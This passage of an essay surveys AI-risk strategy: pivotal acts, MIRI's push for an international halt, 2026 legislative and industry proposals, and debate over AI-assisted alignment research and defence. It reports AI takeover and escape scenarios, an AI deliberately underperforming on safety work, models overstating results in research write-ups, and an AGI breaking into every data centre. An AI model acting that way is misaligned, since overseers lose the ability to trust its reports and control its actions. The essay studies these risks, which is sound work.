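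Yudkowsky was as frank about force as he had asked Critch to be. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that both strikes were by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons. They are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the rogue datacenter were in China or Russia.

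MIRI made the same turn. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) dates the institute's shift towards policy and communications to mid-2023. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, an international halt had seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous AI from spreading. It then became more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, while the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

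The update describes political efforts as very unlikely to save humanity, but likelier to succeed than any other plan MIRI knew of. Christiano had argued something close to this in 2022. As a fallback, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decided to. This resembles the emergency power that Critch thought humanity, but not labs, should have.

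MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes a halt lasting "a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky considers the outcome in the book's title about as certain as rocks falling off cliffs. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that company self-regulation and local bans won't be enough, because stopping one company or one country doesn't change where the world is heading. In May, MIRI (2026) was still drawing attention to calls for an international ban.

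This turn is consistent with point 7 and partly follows from it. If no weak AI can do the job and nobody can align a strong one in time, the only hope left is for people to act without AI. The 2022 list allowed for this, because point 4 made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. Yudkowsky's treaty is an attempt at something close to such a halt. But it would limit the use of chips much more directly than the invention of better algorithms, so by his own reasoning it might only delay strong AI.

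The turn revises point 6, which says that whoever has AGI must use it to carry out a pivotal act. It also weakens the clause in point 7 about what people can't do now. In 2021 Yudkowsky could find no act within human reach that would be enough. He now publicly advocates one, although he has never called it likely. He has changed his mind about what governments might be willing to do, but he still claims that any AI strong enough to be decisive would be dangerous.

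Yudkowsky's support for the treaty brings his position partly closer to Critch's, since many states would have to carry it out together. But Critch valued a process that could happen step by step, and Yudkowsky thinks the separate steps are of little use until together they cover the whole world.

### The Overton window in 2026

In point 6, Yudkowsky predicted that all known pivotal acts would stay outside the Overton window. Taken literally, the forecast has held up so far, because it concerned acts carried out with an AGI, and no prominent politician is proposing that a lab use one to disable everyone else's computers. But readers might also have expected him to think that a legal ban on advanced AI would remain unmentionable, and people now discuss one.

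In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in the political magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

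People inside the industry have asked for less. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit.

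None of these is a binding halt. The Act hasn't become law, and if it passed it would bind only the United States, which Yudkowsky thinks would leave the danger in place. The letter calls for tools that would make pacing possible, and Amodei's proposed wait would last at most about three months, the low end of Yudkowsky's 2021 estimate of how long the first builders would have. Critch was right that evidence of what AI can do would bring outsiders into the debate, and much of that evidence came from ordinary products such as ChatGPT. Wentworth doubted whether the evidence would lead them to stop anyone, and by early December 2026 it hadn't.

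## Could many modest uses of AI add up to enough?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that no single use of weak AI would stop every other developer, many small uses together might still get people through the danger. Christiano made this objection in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act seems misguided, because AI can greatly reduce the risk without any particular act being pivotal.

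Christiano lists three ways aligned AI systems could help. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. An AI that escapes into a world full of insecure computers and easy profits can quickly gather machines and money. If other AI systems have already secured the computers and are competing for the profits, the escaped AI will grow more slowly.

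The demonstrations resemble Ngo's 2021 proposal to frighten world leaders, which Yudkowsky dismissed as superhuman manipulation. But an AI could help researchers set up an experiment that other experts then repeat, and the result wouldn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

None of this contradicts point 7 as Yudkowsky wrote it, since none of the three would by itself stop every other builder. Christiano rejects the conclusion Yudkowsky draws from point 7, that somebody must do something decisive with a dangerous AGI.

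### Useful before dangerous

The objection depends on AI becoming useful well before it becomes catastrophic. Christiano expected AI systems to start making small contributions to research, by generating ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also found Yudkowsky's stories of sudden nanotechnology unrealistic, arguing that before any AI could overpower people that way, other systems would have either transformed research or killed everyone by more mundane means.

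Speeding up both kinds of research equally isn't enough, though. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous AI is four years away and a solution to alignment is ten years away. If AI doubles the pace of both, the dangerous AI arrives in two years and the solution in five, which is still too late, and governments have lost two years to act. For the solution to arrive in time, alignment research would have to speed up at least two and a half times as much as capabilities research. Christiano concedes that faster research doesn't make the problem go away, since people who can't solve alignment have no obvious reason to think AI will.

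Christiano also responds to point 11, Yudkowsky's argument that training on safe, cheap tasks won't safely produce an AI able to build nanotechnology. Christiano expects developers to train early systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects that at first involve many people, so no single AI would have to do a whole project alone.

One commenter thought Christiano had misread point 11. The commenter took it to mean that an AI that learns enough from small tasks to build nanotechnology has learned the general core of intelligence, and will kill its makers once they set it to work. On that reading, the dispute is about whether people can split a very hard project into pieces that each need only limited ability.

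Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubts that many modest uses of AI could add up to enough. A checker can validate each step of a formal proof separately, but Kosoy thinks most reasoning works differently, because people run experiments, build models to explain the results and use the models to decide what to try next. A long informal argument may rely on a way of thinking that the reader has to learn first and can't learn from one small piece. People do divide up large engineering projects, but usually after somebody has understood the problem well enough to know where to divide it.

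### How small reductions in risk add up

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% a year. The chance of getting through five years without one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the five-year risk is about 67%. Now suppose people take four modest measures, each of which cuts the remaining yearly risk by a fifth. The yearly risk falls to 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, and the five-year risk falls to about 35%. That risk is still large, but the four measures have nearly halved it, though none of them is a pivotal act.

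If the danger never ends, however, the risk keeps accumulating. At 8% a year, it reaches about 82% over twenty years. The four measures only slow the accumulation, so that the world takes thirteen years to run the risk it would otherwise have run in five.

The extra eight years are valuable if people use them to achieve something lasting. If a reliable alignment method starts to spread after the fifth year, and the yearly risk halves every year from then on, the total risk levels off at about 40%.

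The example assumes that each measure reduces the danger from every source. If half of the original 20% came from developers whom none of the measures affected, the yearly risk would fall only to about 14%, and the five-year risk to 53%. No number of further measures of the same kind would bring the yearly risk below 10%. Yudkowsky is talking about these unaffected developers when he says that the next laboratory will destroy the world anyway.

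People also disagree about whether the danger can be reduced gradually. One critic of the term "pivotal act" pointed out that nuclear power stations are safe mainly because of many layers of protection, and only rarely because of a heroic rescue. They challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Bensinger answered that AGI is too new for history to be much of a guide, and that he saw no smooth path to a good future without major deliberate action. Another participant thought small changes might add up, but warned that many vague plans sound helpful yet would leave the world in danger even if people carried out all of them.

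### Alignment research as the lasting measure

Alignment research is the main candidate for a use of AI with a lasting effect, because a method that made powerful AI safe would remove the danger at its source, at least for the developers who used it. On 5 September 2021, Ngo raised alignment research as a possible pivotal act, in which an AI would "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can".

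Yudkowsky replied that having an AI solve alignment would be more dangerous than having one design nanosystems. In his view, a subject is dangerous if a powerful mind that understands it can easily see harmful strategies. An AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than nanotechnology. If people could align an AI well enough for that, he said, they should first carry out some other pivotal act that required less alignment.

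Yudkowsky was thinking of a superintelligence, whereas Christiano had in mind weaker AI systems that do research. Christiano argued that developers would train their systems mainly for research and give them tools designed for it, so the systems would probably surpass people at research before they did at manipulation. When a commenter questioned how much such systems could do, he agreed that they probably wouldn't make human alignment researchers unnecessary while they were still worse than people in many ways, but he thought they might still contribute a great deal.

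Such help is of little use unless people can tell good work from bad. Christiano understands Yudkowsky to be saying that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, and calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Mathematics is a good example, since a computer can check a proof that no person has understood, but alignment research has no such checker.

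The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps people build still better AI. In the other, people use trustworthy AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the same purpose. People have to make the second loop outpace the first, or use it to restrain the first. Besides alignment research, Carlsmith has in mind using AI to forecast risks, watch for rogue systems, and help rival countries negotiate and verify agreements. He calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

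Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but have no way to take over from humanity. The view that there is no sweet spot is close to point 7. But whether an AI can take over depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI, so modest measures such as better security and monitoring can raise the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous (S in the earlier notation). Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may not exist, or that AI may progress through it too quickly for anyone to benefit.

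Carlsmith takes three objections seriously. People may be unable to evaluate the AI's work, an AI that wants power may deliberately do worse on safety research than on other tasks, and an AI able to help may also be able to take over. He quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that plans to have AI solve alignment get the order wrong, since people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on it for that. This is Yudkowsky's dilemma, which applies in full only if alignment research can't begin with systems too weak to take over. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before making a serious attempt.

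### What AI contributed to research in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was also writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

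This is roughly the stage Christiano predicted, in which AI is useful for research but hasn't doubled the pace of research. Claude was also writing AI code without causing a catastrophe, and this is one of the activities Yudkowsky ranked as more dangerous than nanotechnology. But he was ranking the uses of a superintelligence, so this shows only that writing AI code wasn't lethal at the level AI had reached.

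The most favourable test result concerns the choice of experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. With only eight problems, this estimate of efficiency is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

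The leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so progress has sped up on only one of the two measures.

Models did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would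 have misled people who relied on them.

The two results are compatible, because Sherburn gave the models a problem to work on, while Epoch AI required a new idea. If alignment needs new ideas, as Yudkowsky believes, Epoch AI's result is more relevant, but it comes from a single test of one invention and may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

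Neither test was about safety research. For that, Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, all written by Claude. Models had to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time and the worst 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced researcher would score 77%.

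The researchers also found it hard to predict which experiment would be worthwhile. Before they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Anthropic removed the judgements they weren't confident about, other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time. This counts against Christiano's view that checking is much easier than inventing, but it doesn't refute it, because predicting whether an experiment will be worthwhile is harder than checking a finished one.

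Companies also have to choose to use AI's labour for safety. In an October 2025 interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, 80,000 Hours noted that AI companies say they will redirect resources to alignment and security, but that none has committed to a specific share of its AI labour. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to assess risks and to develop and test safety measures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic is least certain that anyone can solve alignment if AI takes over its own development completely, because rare cases of misalignment could then compound from one generation to the next.

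### Defending against somebody else's AI

Even if alignment research succeeds, a careless developer could ignore it. Kosoy therefore prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI rather than a pivotal act. That term leaves open what form the protection takes, but Kosoy thinks such a system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to run it. On this view, weak AI would still not be enough.

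Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, considered in 2022 what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. He imagined that DeepMind builds an aligned AGI and uses it for cancer research, and that Meta builds a lethal one the following year. DeepMind's AGI might be able to protect everyone, but doing so might require breaking into every data centre on Earth, including secret military ones. Byrnes doubted that managers cautious enough to build an aligned AGI would let it do that. He thought a pivotal act might be necessary, and was more confident that people need to find out whether it is.

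Shulman replied that an aligned AGI with a head start could expand into space, where mining asteroids is politically acceptable, and build enough technology and hardware to neutralise attacks. This might work, but it requires an extremely powerful AI. Someone else suggested giving other developers a safe design. Byrnes asked what would happen if the first eleven accepted it and the twelfth didn't. If twelve developers each had an independent 90% chance of accepting, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them did.

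What weaker AI can contribute depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary only if people can't realistically defend themselves. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that attackers have often had the advantage, because defenders must secure many weak points and an attacker needs only one.

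Software security was already a practical test of this in 2026, and AI was finding far more flaws than people were fixing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, although some of the reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have acted on them. Large companies can move faster. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October.

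*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of them. Because that share held steady while the total doubled, attackers were exploiting about twice as many flaws as before. So although AI had been very useful to defenders, it had not clearly made software safer. An unaligned AI could exploit any open flaw it found.

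Carlsmith suggests that AI might eventually prove enough code secure to improve cybersecurity in general, and that this improvement would last longer than fixing flaws one at a time. Even then, a company could train a dangerous AI on its own computers, but that AI would find it harder to spread to anyone else's.
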